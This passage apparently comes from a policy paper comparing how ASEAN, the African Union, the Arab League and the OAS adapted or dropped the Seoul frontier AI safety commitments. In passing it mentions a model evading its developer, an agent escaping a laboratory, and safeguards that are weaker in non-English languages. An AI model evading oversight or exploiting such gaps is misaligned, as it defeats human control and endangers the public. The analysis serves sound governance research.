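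In Manila, Anwar was more critical of the industry. The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026) reports that he warned against letting global technology corporations dictate how AI develops and who governs it, and wanted ASEAN's members to keep their data independent. His warning resembles Acharya's norm subsidiarity, except that the powerful actors are companies instead of states. It could also apply to the Seoul commitments, under which the companies set their own thresholds. At the same meetings, Malaysia turned to China for help with safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

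### National rules that go further

Several members have done more domestically than ASEAN asks. Feliren (2026), in *AI rules in South-east Asia*, advises companies in the region to learn which rules are voluntary and which are mandatory. The mandatory ones include data protection laws, industry-specific rules and new AI legislation.

**Vietnam** has gone furthest in law. Its AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) explains that laws of this kind follow the EU in sorting AI systems by the harm they can do. Riskier systems face stricter requirements for documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight. Vietnam therefore requires practices that ASEAN only recommends. But like ASEAN's first guide, this approach classifies systems by their use, so it may not cover a dangerous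 general-purpose model until someone puts it to a risky use.

Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Two days before the law took effect, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium. That would have postponed the law for all systems, including new ones, until about September 2027.

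Kashyap is more concerned with what suppliers must disclose during such delays than with how long the delays last. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system needs the supplier's evidence, and someone has to be responsible when the model changes or fails. Disclosure here is meant for the buyer, whereas under the Seoul commitments companies report mainly to the public and trusted governments. In a region that imports most of its advanced AI, a buyer's right to see test results might be more useful than another published framework.

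**Malaysia** is preparing a law and a safety institute. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that on 24 November Gobind told parliament that the planned AI Governance Bill would introduce incident reporting so that the government could find patterns and adjust its safeguards. The government is also working on crisis protocols and mandatory responses for high-risk areas. One of Gobind's examples was children who become emotionally dependent on chatbots, a harm that neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU's list of four mandatory risks singles out. The health ministry and the ministry for women and families would help carry out the measures.

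The planned Malaysia AI Safety Institute would research, test and assess risks and develop standards. It would therefore do testing at the national level, which CADE does not list among the network's tasks. Malaysia has promoted both the institute and the network, so the regional declaration, like the institute, may be more a result of Malaysia's national policy than a cause of it.

**Singapore** has no general AI law, but it has the region's longest record of testing. In 2022 its government launched AI Verify, a set of tests and software companies can use to check their AI systems, and in 2024 it added Project Moonshot, which does the same for large language models. That year it also made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The institute joined the international network, whose members have tested models together. In a 2025 exercise, Singapore and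 others tested models in ten languages, including Malay, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. A developer that tests only in English would miss this weakness, which matters in a region where most people use AI in other languages.

Singapore has also brought regional concerns to the network. When the institutes began testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led on cybersecurity. This is a better example of Acharya's last stage than anything AI SAFE has done so far, because a local priority has changed what an international body tests. Singapore has also used law to address deepfakes, with a 2024 act that bans realistic fake videos, images and recordings of candidates during elections.

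**Indonesia** issued a circular on AI ethics in December 2023. It asks companies and other operators of electronic systems to respect values such as inclusivity, transparency and data protection, but it sets no penalties of its own. In 2025 the government prepared a national roadmap and a presidential regulation on AI ethics. **Thailand** held a consultation in 2025 on principles for an AI law, under which each sector's regulators would decide which uses to prohibit or treat as high-risk. Like ASEAN, both countries started from the uses of AI rather than the capabilities of models.

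Governments in the region have also shown that they can stop a service without an AI law. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, because people were using it to create sexual images of others without their consent. They restored access after the company committed to stronger safeguards. The governments, not the developer, decided that the safeguards were inadequate, and they acted after release. Such a block protects people in one country from one service, but it would do little against a stolen model or an agent that had escaped from a laboratory in California.

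ASEAN's members have often influenced ASEAN. Singapore's framework came before ASEAN's first guide, and Malaysia designed AI SAFE. Vietnam's law resembles the EU's more than it resembles any ASEAN text.

### Dilution, or a first step?

On one reading, ASEAN diluted the commitments. It kept the word "safety" but dropped the thresholds and the stop condition, and its network has no power over developers. DEFA strengthens this reading by showing that members accept binding rules when they want them badly enough. They spent more than three years on an agreement they expect to double the region's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030, but their declaration on AI safety is voluntary.

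Defenders of ASEAN can argue that its members are too unequal for stricter commitments. Singapore has a safety institute with experience of joint tests, while Laos and Timor-Leste would struggle to staff one. A duty to evaluate models would be meaningless in a country where nobody can do it. A network that trains officials and shares methods might do more good, and ASEAN can add duties later, as it did when DEFA replaced a narrower agreement on electronic commerce. MyDIGITAL presents AI SAFE as a collaborative project that allows for members' different stages of development.

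ASEAN's lack of frontier companies is a less convincing reason to think it doesn't need frontier rules. Most of the developers that the EU regulates are American, and they comply because they want access to its market. ASEAN has about 680 million people, more than the EU, but it has no common regulator that could make market access conditional on safety, and its members have shown no sign of wanting one.

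Unequal capacity is a good explanation for the absence of binding tests but a weaker one for the missing stop condition. ASEAN could have urged developers to keep the promises they had already made in Seoul, which would have required no laboratory, budget or transfer of sovereignty. The expanded guide and the declaration both came after Seoul, but apparently neither does this. The drafters may have seen those promises as a matter between the companies and their home governments. The Seoul text supports that view by naming those governments among its trusted actors.

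## What did African, Arab and Latin American bodies do with them?

ASEAN wrote its first guide before the Seoul commitments existed, but the African Union's drafters had two months to respond to them. In May 2024, ministers from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda agreed with other governments in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. That July in Accra, ministers from the African Union's 55 member states adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The strategy sets no thresholds, and its survey of international AI policy omits the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

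The drafters relied more on UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. In 2021 its members unanimously adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, with principles such as transparency, non-discrimination and human autonomy. UNESCO gave technical support for the African strategy, which recommends UNESCO's method for assessing the impact of AI systems. African governments helped adopt the UNESCO text, but most of them had no part in the Seoul summit. The strategy therefore mostly localizes an ethics norm that they had already adopted.

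### Which risks come first?

The strategy's main purpose is development. The African Union wants AI to improve farming, health care, education and adaptation to climate change, and it fears that the continent will fall further behind because it lacks data, computing power and skilled people.

It sorts the risks into four groups. Environmental risks include carbon emissions, electronic waste, and data centres that use scarce water for cooling. System-level risks are bias and the misuse of personal data. Structural risks include job losses, a wider gap between men and women, and unequal access to AI. Risks to African values include disinformation, unlawful surveillance, and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

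*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) contrasts these groups with the EU's categories, which sort AI systems by how dangerous they are. It connects the attention to the environment with Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil, much of it caused by foreign companies.

The strategy's summary lists bias, discrimination and job losses first, although the strategy does not formally rank the four groups. It also raises frequent concerns about dependence, including that foreign technology may undermine national sovereignty and that models built around English spread the worldviews of richer countries. It calls for African governments to manage their own data and for African investors to provide most of the money.

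### A list from the Bletchley summit

The African strategy's section on safety and security does draw directly on a background paper for the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. Its list of threats cites the paper and repeats, in nearly the same words, the paper's division of risks into digital, political and physical ones.

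The African drafters added illegal surveillance and technology-facilitated violence against women to the digital risks. They also added military systems to the physical risks, although the British paper had deliberately excluded military uses. Their list omits the British warning that generative AI could help violent groups use chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

This looks like Acharya's grafting and pruning, but the pruning may have been accidental, because the African list closely follows the British paper's opening summary, which does not mention these weapons. They appear only in a more detailed list later in the paper. The additions were clearly deliberate. They include surveillance and military systems, which are dangers that governments themselves can create.

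The African Union's strategy addresses severe risks. The same section warns that a system might wrongly predict a conflict, leading each side to raise its readiness in response to the other. Elsewhere, the strategy asks the African Union Commission, the organization's executive, to lead Africa's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It leaves these risks to diplomats and researchers and gives developers no duties concerning them.

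| Element | Nearest provision in the African Union's strategy | Change from Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Continuous assessment of safety risks, and African-led research on short- and long-term risks | Kept, but moved from developers to governments and researchers |
| Risk thresholds | Advice to make regulation "risk-based" | Dropped; no level of risk counts as intolerable |
| Mitigation | Technical standards, stronger cybersecurity, media literacy | Reinterpreted as protecting society from harmful uses |
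| Stop condition | An ethics board to review plans for large new AI systems | Reinterpreted as outside review, with no stated power to refuse |
| Security of model weights | No unauthorized access to AI systems, and quick repair of breaches | Weakened to general security |
| Disclosure with outside scrutiny | Public registers of AI systems in use, including incidents and how to complain | Reinterpreted for the people affected |

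The most surprising item is the ethics board, an independent body that would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a significant potential impact on African societies. It would examine each project before anyone built the system, which is stricter about who decides than the approach in Seoul, where each company kept the right to judge its own models.

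The strategy does not explain whether the board could refuse an application, or what would happen to a group that never applied. The board is probably modeled on a university ethics committee, which has power because the university can withhold approval, but the African Union has no such power over a laboratory in California.

The registers would also go beyond Seoul by listing the AI systems in use in each country, the groups those systems may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. Someone wrongly denied a benefit by an automated system could use such a register, but would get little help from a company's safety framework. The registers would not cover models still in training, however.

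The African Union asks foreign developers mainly for resources. In a call for action, it urges the private sector to invest in AI and help Africa build data sets, computing capacity and skills. It also plans to seek technical and financial assistance from global companies, which it says often use data that Africans generate. It does not ask these companies for test results or access to their models, nor does it remind them of their promises in Seoul. Member states are to write rules for "advanced and complex AI Systems" themselves.

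### Kigali and after

African ministers and officials did acknowledge the summits a year later. The preamble to the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on 4 April at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, refers to the "foundational outcomes" of Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The African Union, 52 states and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development, signed it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic are the only African Union members missing from the list.

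The declaration's commitments include none of the promises that companies made in Seoul. The signatories promise AI education, shared data sets, regional data centres and an "Africa-first" approach to public purchasing. They also announce a $60 billion fund. On governance, they support national policies that follow the continental strategy. This falls short of decoupling, since the signatories never claimed to adopt the Seoul norms. Diplomats often mention earlier meetings in a preamble without adopting the agreements made there.

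The declaration does endorse two bodies that could deal with severe risks later. An African AI Scientific Panel would study AI's risks and benefits for the continent. An Africa AI Council would coordinate policy under Smart Africa's steering committee, which the African Union Commission co-chairs with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025), in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, reports that the summit endorsed the council only in principle and that the Gates Foundation supported the declaration's launch.

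The African Union has since done its most visible work on AI through its Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts. The African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* describes a group of regional representatives, officials and outside experts who assess how AI affects peace, security and governance, and advise on cybersecurity, misinformation and the ethical use of AI in military operations. The group reports every six months and has a renewable four-year term. It resembles the expert group that the strategy called for, so the African Union has taken on a new task. This is the kind of institutional change Acharya looks for. But the group's listed tasks do not include testing frontier models.

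The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) followed a ministerial meeting on AI on 16 April. Gedion Timothewos, Ethiopia's foreign minister, chaired the meeting, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026). APS's *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework* (2026) reports that Algeria asked there for an integrated continental framework for AI governance.

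Amani Africa's *From Optimism to AI Realism*, an analysis by a think tank that follows the Council, warns of "policy fragmentation across the AU system", which a single framework would address. Its own priorities include data protection, the digital divide and human control of military AI. South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, welcomed the separate AI for Africa Initiative as reinforcing the continental strategy, the data policy framework and the African free trade area's protocol on digital trade.

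The first phase of the strategy ends in 2026. By then the African Union was supposed to have set up an advisory board and centres of excellence, and to have begun creating governance frameworks. A review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects starts in 2028. The strategy also includes commitments to a centre of excellence on AI safety and security and an annual conference on the subject. The centre's task is to analyse risks to infrastructure and democratic institutions. It could become an African counterpart to the safety institutes, but the strategy does not mention testing models before release.

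Okolo and Raji call the strategy non-binding guidance that prepares for a binding regional instrument. Any such instrument may take a long time to take effect. The African Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it entered into force only in June 2023.

### Human control as a human right

Another African body, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, had taken up human control of AI before the summits began. The Commission monitors how states apply the continent's human rights charter. In its *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), it recognized that AI and robotics bring both "opportunities and perils" for human rights. According to the African Union's strategy, the resolution also called on states to keep AI under human control and proposed codifying this requirement as a human rights principle.

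The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights published a draft of its *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) on 8 April, four days after the Kigali declaration. Amnesty International's *DRAFT Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* quotes the Commission's concern about "serious risks to privacy, equality, economic and social rights", particularly without meaningful human control. ICNL (2025), which works on civil society law, submitted comments with members of an African alliance for digital rights. The Commission has also sent the UN its views on military AI.

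The norm of human control would be a good basis for addressing the frontier companies' concern about losing control of a model. The Commission was probably thinking of machines that make decisions about people, such as whom to arrest or shoot, but a model that evades its developer violates the principle even more plainly. The African Union's drafters summarized the resolution but did not use it to argue for duties on developers.

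### National policies and Kenya's place in the network

The strategy leaves most implementation to member states. When the African Union adopted it, six countries had stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. By July 2025, Okolo and Raji counted 13 countries with a strategy or a draft policy. The seven additions were Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zambia.

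The strategy had less influence than the numbers suggest. The second count includes drafts. The African Union had also already listed five of the seven additions, all but Lesotho and Zambia, among the countries working on AI policies or institutions in 2024. Those five governments might well have finished their policies without a continental strategy.

Some governments are now moving from strategies to laws. Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled draft AI laws, according to allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), an analysis by Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u. According to its subtitle, copying the European model won't work.

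Nigeria's House of Representatives combined four AI bills and passed them at second reading in December 2024. One would require risk assessment and mitigation and set penalties. Okolo and Raji criticize it for not dividing risks into levels and for lacking technical specifications. Without these, a developer could assess a dangerous model, report that the risk was high and release it anyway.

Kenya's 2023 bill on robotics and AI would create a professional society and license these technologies. Okolo and Raji report complaints that the bill is narrow and hard to enforce. Licensing is closer to a stop condition than a code of ethics is, because the authority can refuse to grant a licence. But a Kenyan licence would have little effect on training in another country.

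Kenya was the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. In 2025 it took part in the network's multilingual tests, which included Kiswahili. This gives Kenya practical testing experience that the African Union lacks. However, Kenya belongs to the network in its own right and cannot speak for the Union's other 54 members. If it shared its methods through the Union's planned conference, it could become the insider proponent that the summit norms have lacked in Africa.

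Other governments also want their own testing capacity. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* describes a centre that should help African businesses adopt AI responsibly and rely less on outside assessments.

### The case for an African safety agenda

The wish for independent assessment is central to African researchers' case. Okolo and Raji argue that AI systems trained mostly on Western data often work badly elsewhere because they do not fit local conditions and cultures. Tests designed around the same data and languages may miss these failures. The bodies that decide what counts as safe meet mostly in rich countries. The African Union complains that travel is expensive, that its experts often do not hear about meetings, and that many Africans at the centre of these discussions have moved abroad.

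*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) calls for the continent to build its own institutions. Many of its 25 authors work at African universities and research centres. According to the University of Cape Town's summary, the paper proposes an African AI Safety Institute for research and testing, and early warning systems that include benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. It also calls for governance based on human rights, public education about AI, and an annual safety forum at African Union level.

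Much of this builds on the continental strategy, which already promises a conference and a centre of excellence. Rachel Adams, the paper's second author, is also thanked in the strategy for her contributions. In Acharya's terms, she and her colleagues are plausible insider proponents, since they know the official text and argue in its language.

They have also started to build an organization. On 28 September 2025, the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The hub is one of 13 research labs in the AI for Development (AI4D) programme, according to the South African technology news site ITWeb. Canadian and Swedish development agencies have supported the programme. Foreign money could make the hub look like an outside project, which is dangerous for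 an insider proponent. In AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*, Chinasa Okolo instead presents the hub as a way for Africa to lead in "defining what AI safety means in our context".

A wider definition can still include the dangers that companies discussed in Seoul. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent when asked in English but answers when asked in Hausa, the gap endangers people everywhere. A Hausa benchmark could reveal it, but few large developers are likely to build one without outside pressure.

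Other researchers doubt that African governments give safety enough attention under any definition. Iluobe and Selvan examined speeches, press releases, public statements and national strategies in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026). They argue that governments are highly attentive to what AI could do for their economies but "devote comparatively little attention to AI safety". They attribute this economic focus to a desire to catch up. They also note that debates about AI's future tend to overlook Africa, partly because it mostly consumes frontier AI rather than producing it.

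In the Cambridge document study, the African Union's papers mentioned AI risks more often than the other three forums' papers did, though official texts are better evidence of what governments want to emphasize than of what they fear. Most of the risks in the African Union's continental strategy are harms that Africans already experience. A ministry with a small staff can act against fraud or a biased lending system but has little chance of stopping a training run abroad.

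Still, Iluobe and Selvan have identified a serious gap, because countries that only consume AI are not protected from its misuse. An engineered disease would spread to countries that never built an AI model, and many African health systems would struggle to contain it. The British paper that the African Union cites also warned that open-source models put malicious uses within reach of more people, especially when safeguards are weak.

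African governments could press for stricter rules without having frontier laboratories of their own. The African Union (AU) has been a member of the G20 since 2023, and its strategy calls for common positions before major international meetings. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) therefore treats the AU as a possible source of norms as well as a recipient of European rules, American platforms and Chinese infrastructure. But power over infrastructure and agendas remains concentrated outside Africa. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, examines how the EU, the United States and China influence policy on the continent.

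On the whole, the African Union reinterpreted frontier safety as protecting African societies from AI, and dropped the thresholds. Its officials borrowed from one summit paper and later signed a declaration that praised the results, so it did not reject the summit norms. Limited capacity explains why it didn't promise to test models, but other priorities better explain why it asked foreign companies for investment and made no request about safety.

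### The League of Arab States

The League of Arab States has 22 members, ten of which, including Egypt, Morocco and Algeria, also belong to the African Union. The League has an AI strategy and an ethics charter, but it cannot regulate developers, so both texts depend on national governments to give them force.

Unlike the African Union and ASEAN, the Arab League has a member, the United Arab Emirates, that is home to companies with Seoul commitments. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates joined the Bletchley Declaration and later agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds. Arab governments have therefore encountered the frontier norms directly, and at least two had no objection to them in principle.

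Ethics charters rarely contain risk thresholds or rules on model weights. They normally set out principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability for everyone who designs or uses AI. If the League's charter follows this pattern, it reinterprets safety as ethics, much as UNESCO's recommendation does. We would need to compare each provision, as above for the African Union, to establish whether the League also left out the stop condition. If it did, a lack of companies or money would be a poor explanation, at least for the Gulf members. Their governments may prefer to deal with frontier developers themselves.

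The Arab ICT Organization, which works on technology policy under the Arab League, has also taken part in safety work outside the summits. One of its experts is listed as a contributor to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference. The report discusses how to prevent major global risks from AI and proposes a framework centred on the UN. Contributors may only have commented on a draft, so the League has not necessarily endorsed the proposals. But a UN framework would give Arab states without frontier companies a more secure place than the Seoul commitments do.

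### Latin America and the Organization of American States

According to the African Union's strategy, Latin American ministers also drew on UNESCO's recommendation in the Santiago Declaration of 2023, which represents 20 countries and seeks regional cooperation on AI governance and better regional capacity. The ministers met in October, about a week before the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley summit, so they had no summit norms to adopt or reject.

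They had another opportunity after Seoul, when ministers met in Cartagena, Colombia, in August 2024 and in Montevideo that October. The Cartagena declaration concerns ethical governance, education and the growth of AI industries, and the Montevideo declaration concerns a regional approach to governance and AI's effects on society. Neither is mainly about frontier models.

This emphasis on ethics and development probably reflects other priorities more than opposition to frontier safety. Brazil and Chile had joined the Bletchley Declaration, and Chile and Mexico were among the governments that agreed in Seoul to develop thresholds. Different officials may have attended the Santiago and Montevideo meetings, and UNESCO, which helped organize them, had its own recommendation to promote. The regional declarations are also political statements by ministers, and there is no permanent regional regulator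 to carry them out.

The Organization of American States (OAS) is a standing body with a wider membership. Its main work on AI is an inter-American framework on data governance and AI, which advises governments on their own policies and institutions. The framework therefore recasts AI governance as a task of public administration, and companies' decisions to train or release a model fall outside its main purpose.

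Lack of capacity cannot fully explain this choice, because the OAS includes the United States and Canada, where ten of the sixteen companies that first made the Seoul commitments are based. Latin American governments could use OAS meetings to ask the United States, which has the most power over those companies, for test results or warnings about dangerous models. But the United States would have to agree to any common text, and it can already deal with its own companies without the OAS.

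## Why do some elements survive and others disappear?

The OAS imposes no duties on frontier developers, although most of the original Seoul signatories are based in its member states. Only one of those signatories is based in the EU, yet the EU regulates every frontier developer that sells there. Having developers in the region therefore cannot fully explain why some organizations keep more of the safety commitments than others.

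The EU, ASEAN and the African Union all kept some form of risk assessment, mitigation and disclosure. Only the EU kept risk thresholds and a stop condition that apply to developers. ASEAN and the African Union replaced the security of model weights with general cybersecurity.

At least five explanations are plausible. A region may keep what fits its older norms, or only those duties that someone in the region could perform. It may drop elements that it lacks the staff and laboratories to apply. Companies may have lobbied against the costliest parts. Or the region may have adopted what outside sponsors, such as foreign governments and UN agencies, offered. The table shows what each explanation predicts and which element would best distinguish it from the others.

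| Explanation | EU | ASEAN | African Union | Most telling element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with regional norms | Keeps what resembles product law | Resists outside checks on its members | Accepts more outside review than ASEAN | Outside scrutiny |
| Frontier developers in the region | Keeps all six elements | Drops duties that only a developer can perform | Same as ASEAN | Security of model weights |
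| Capacity | Keeps all six elements | Drops expensive elements, keeps cheap ones | Same as ASEAN | Stop condition, which is cheap to endorse |
| Company pressure | Weakens the costliest duties | Weakens the costliest duties | Changes little, as its strategy gives companies no duties | Disclosure of commercial secrets |
| Competing sponsors | Has no need of a sponsor | Takes help that comes without conditions | Follows the sponsor that helped with drafting | Risk thresholds, which some sponsors' texts lack |

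### Older norms

ASEAN has a rule of non-interference, while the African Union involves itself more in its members' affairs, as Coe found. ASEAN should therefore be warier of outside scrutiny, and the two organizations' AI documents fit that expectation. The African Union's strategy proposes an ethics board to review large AI systems before anyone builds them, while ASEAN's expanded guide only recommends third-party tests. Both are only advice, so the difference is modest support for this explanation.

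But non-interference does not explain the missing stop condition, because the norm concerns how governments treat one another. Asking OpenAI or Google to hold back a dangerous model does not interfere in the affairs of Vietnam or Laos. The norm would have given ASEAN's drafters a reason to avoid any checks on members' policies, but no reason to avoid addressing foreign companies. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that ASEAN needs a regional review mechanism to make members apply its principles consistently, and non-interference may well explain why ASEAN has not created one.

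ASEAN prefers voluntary arrangements such as roadmaps, declarations and working groups, which, according to the Lowy Institute, suit members that have little in common politically or economically. This preference explains why the guides are voluntary, but not why they omit the stop condition, since the Seoul commitments were voluntary too.

In the EU, product law explains why the code of practice extends the stop condition to recalls, but not why the drafters moved discrimination, a European priority, off the list of risks that every company must assess.

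### Developers and the staff to check on them

ASEAN and the African Union mostly dropped elements that only a developer can carry out. A hospital in Nairobi can assess the risks of a diagnostic tool and tell its patients about them, but it has no model of its own to withhold. The second explanation therefore predicts well which elements disappear.

It is worse at predicting which governments keep them. The Arab League, like the OAS, has a member that is home to Seoul signatories but imposes no duties on them. None of the sixteen signatories is Australian, but Australia's government has promised to introduce AI safety standards in parliament in early 2027. The standards would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and to maintain security controls at every stage of development, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China*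 (2026). Australia and the EU both have a legislature that can set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell there, and that power seems to matter more than where the developers are based.

The security of model weights matters even in a region without developers, because a company that runs its model in a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia normally keeps a copy of the weights there, and someone could steal it. ASEAN therefore had a reason to keep this element, but its drafters were probably thinking of the companies based in the region, most of which use other firms' models.

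Limited capacity does not seem to be the main reason elements disappear, because both organizations kept risk assessment, which takes resources, and dropped the stop condition, which takes none to endorse. Capacity may still explain part of the pattern, since the kind of risk assessment they kept is less demanding. ASEAN's guides, for example, do not require anyone to test the underlying model for dangerous abilities. Such tests would be hard for Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which the Lowy Institute describes as still in the initial stages of developing and using AI.

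Differences within ASEAN are also evidence against capacity as the explanation. Singapore has the most testing experience but no general AI law, while Vietnam has the strictest law. Capacity appears to affect who tests models more than who legislates. Capacity can also come after a law, as in the EU, where the AI Office still had few staff when enforcement began.

### Companies and ASEAN's draft guide

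In October 2023 Reuters reported that ASEAN had asked technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, to comment on a draft of its first AI guide. The draft was voluntary and, unlike the EU's AI Act, had no category of unacceptable risks. It advised companies to consider cultural differences between countries, and left the details of risk assessment to companies and national regulators. Executives welcomed an approach that limited their compliance costs. IBM's head of government affairs in Asia was pleased that the guide matched the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

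The companies clearly liked the guide, but this does not show that they shaped it. The draft was already voluntary when ASEAN sent it to them, as ASEAN's policy guides usually are. The companies may have influenced earlier versions, or the drafters may have anticipated what they wanted. Measuring their influence would require comparing the drafts from before and after the consultation, and checking the changes against the comments each company submitted.

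No company could have lobbied to remove the stop condition from the guide, because the guide came before the Seoul commitments. By the time the expanded guide came out in 2025, Meta, IBM and Google had accepted that condition in Seoul. They could hardly have objected publicly to a guide that repeated it, though they might have done so privately.

Companies also put pressure on the EU, where the final rules are much stricter. That pressure may help explain some details, such as why companies publish only limited summaries, since full reports could reveal commercial secrets. Vietnam's government brought its AI law into force on schedule even though the industry had asked for a moratorium.

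Trade policy gives companies another way to influence which elements survive. According to the chair's statement from ASEAN's July meetings with outside partners, the United States was consulting the private sector in support of the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (ASEAN, 2026). ASEAN had not yet published the agreement, which includes protections for source code. It is unclear whether the companies saw the text or asked for those protections.

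Governments may also soften their demands without any lobbying. The African Union wants foreign companies to invest in data centres and training, and a ministry that hopes for a data centre may be reluctant to demand test results from the company that would build it. The outcome would look much like the result of successful lobbying, but there would be no meetings or letters as evidence.

### The EU's campaign in Asia

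Before ASEAN had finished its first AI guide, European officials tried to persuade Asian governments to adopt stricter rules. Reuters reported in July 2023 that the EU and its member states had sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines. They wanted these countries to follow the EU with rules requiring companies to disclose AI-generated content and copyrighted material. Many governments preferred to wait or to adopt something more flexible, and officials from Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty regulation would hold back innovation.

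The European campaign failed to win over ASEAN, which then produced a voluntary guide. It may have done better with individual countries. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, and Vietnam's law sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. But neither law proves that European officials persuaded anyone, since both governments could have learned from the Act on their own.

The episode also provides little evidence about frontier safety. In 2023 the EU was promoting an unfinished law that mainly dealt with uses of AI, and the Seoul text did not yet exist. Asian governments were declining binding rules in general and were not asked about a promise to withhold dangerous models.

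By 2026 the EU's official agenda with ASEAN had become more commercial. According to ASEAN, the two sides were working on principles for digital trade and wanted to explore cooperation on AI to support innovation and competitiveness. The EU's entry in the July statement does not mention AI safety or binding rules for AI.

### Offers from Japan, Australia, China and the United States

In July 2026, at least seven of ASEAN's eleven formal partners had plans to cooperate on AI, including Russia, India and Canada. Canada was funding a project on responsible AI governance. Several of the partners made or repeated offers at the Manila summits that November.

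Japan has made the most detailed offer on safety. On 26 October 2025, the day ASEAN's leaders adopted their declaration on the AI Safety Network, it proposed a "co-creation" initiative for AI. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the initiative includes training, help with national AI strategies or laws, and cooperation through a group of countries that support the Hiroshima process. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI initiative* contrasts this "made-to-order" approach, which takes account of local languages and cultures, with the ready-made systems that the United States and China are trying to spread.

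In a joint statement from Hanoi in January, ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers (2026) committed their governments to work together on safety benchmarks and evaluation methods, including through an ASEAN programme on governance and safety testing. They also agreed to map the Hiroshima code onto ASEAN's guide to generative AI, which would show which provisions in the two texts correspond and where there are gaps.

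Japan proposed the joint statement, according to *ICT国際戦略の推進*, part of a white paper by Japan's communications ministry. At the same meeting, it proposed a digital work plan for the year, designed partly to help Japanese companies expand abroad. Promoting a safety code can therefore also serve a sponsor's commercial interests, since companies that already follow the code would find it easier to enter markets with matching rules.

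Japan and ASEAN launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership in Manila on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said AI's rapid development was creating new weaknesses and that the partnership would seek solutions to the most pressing problems. 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択 首相、南シナ海の威圧に「深刻な懸念」* (2026), which translates a summary from Takaichi's office, mentions no duties for developers.

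Australia announced a digital cooperation package the day before. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told ASEAN's leaders that the package would reduce barriers to the digital economy, develop AI safety standards and help train a digital workforce. He also said that "humans must remain in control of AI". According to The Queenslander, the speech gave few details of how Australia would fund or carry out the package. If the standards resemble those Australia plans at home, which it has not yet passed into law, they would include independent evaluation and security controls, two of the six elements.

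China has concentrated on putting AI to use. In July it proposed an "AI+" Action Initiative for adoption at its next summit with ASEAN, and a joint year of AI cooperation in 2027. The outcome of both proposals is unclear. According to ASEAN, the two sides had already set up centres for AI applications and joint innovation, and expected to open another for the AI industry within the year. The July meeting also encouraged more ASEAN members to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. Malaysia, at least, wants more from China on safety, and asked for joint work on safeguards at the Manila meetings.

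The United States held its first ministerial meeting on AI with ASEAN in Singapore on 20 May. World Trade Scanner's *US and ASEAN Launch Inaugural AI Ministerial to Deepen Regional Technology Cooperation* (2026) lists AI governance among the topics, along with trusted supply chains, joint investment and support for small firms. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented "Pax Silica", an American plan for a network of trusted technology partners. On 15 November, Australia, Japan, Britain and Israel signed another US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, mainly in response to China's dominance of them.

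ASEAN also influences its sponsors. After ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed ten principles for tackling online scams, the United States proposed that its president and ASEAN's leaders issue a joint statement on them. Japan, China, Britain and Canada have also offered help against scams.

### Did competition weaken the norm?

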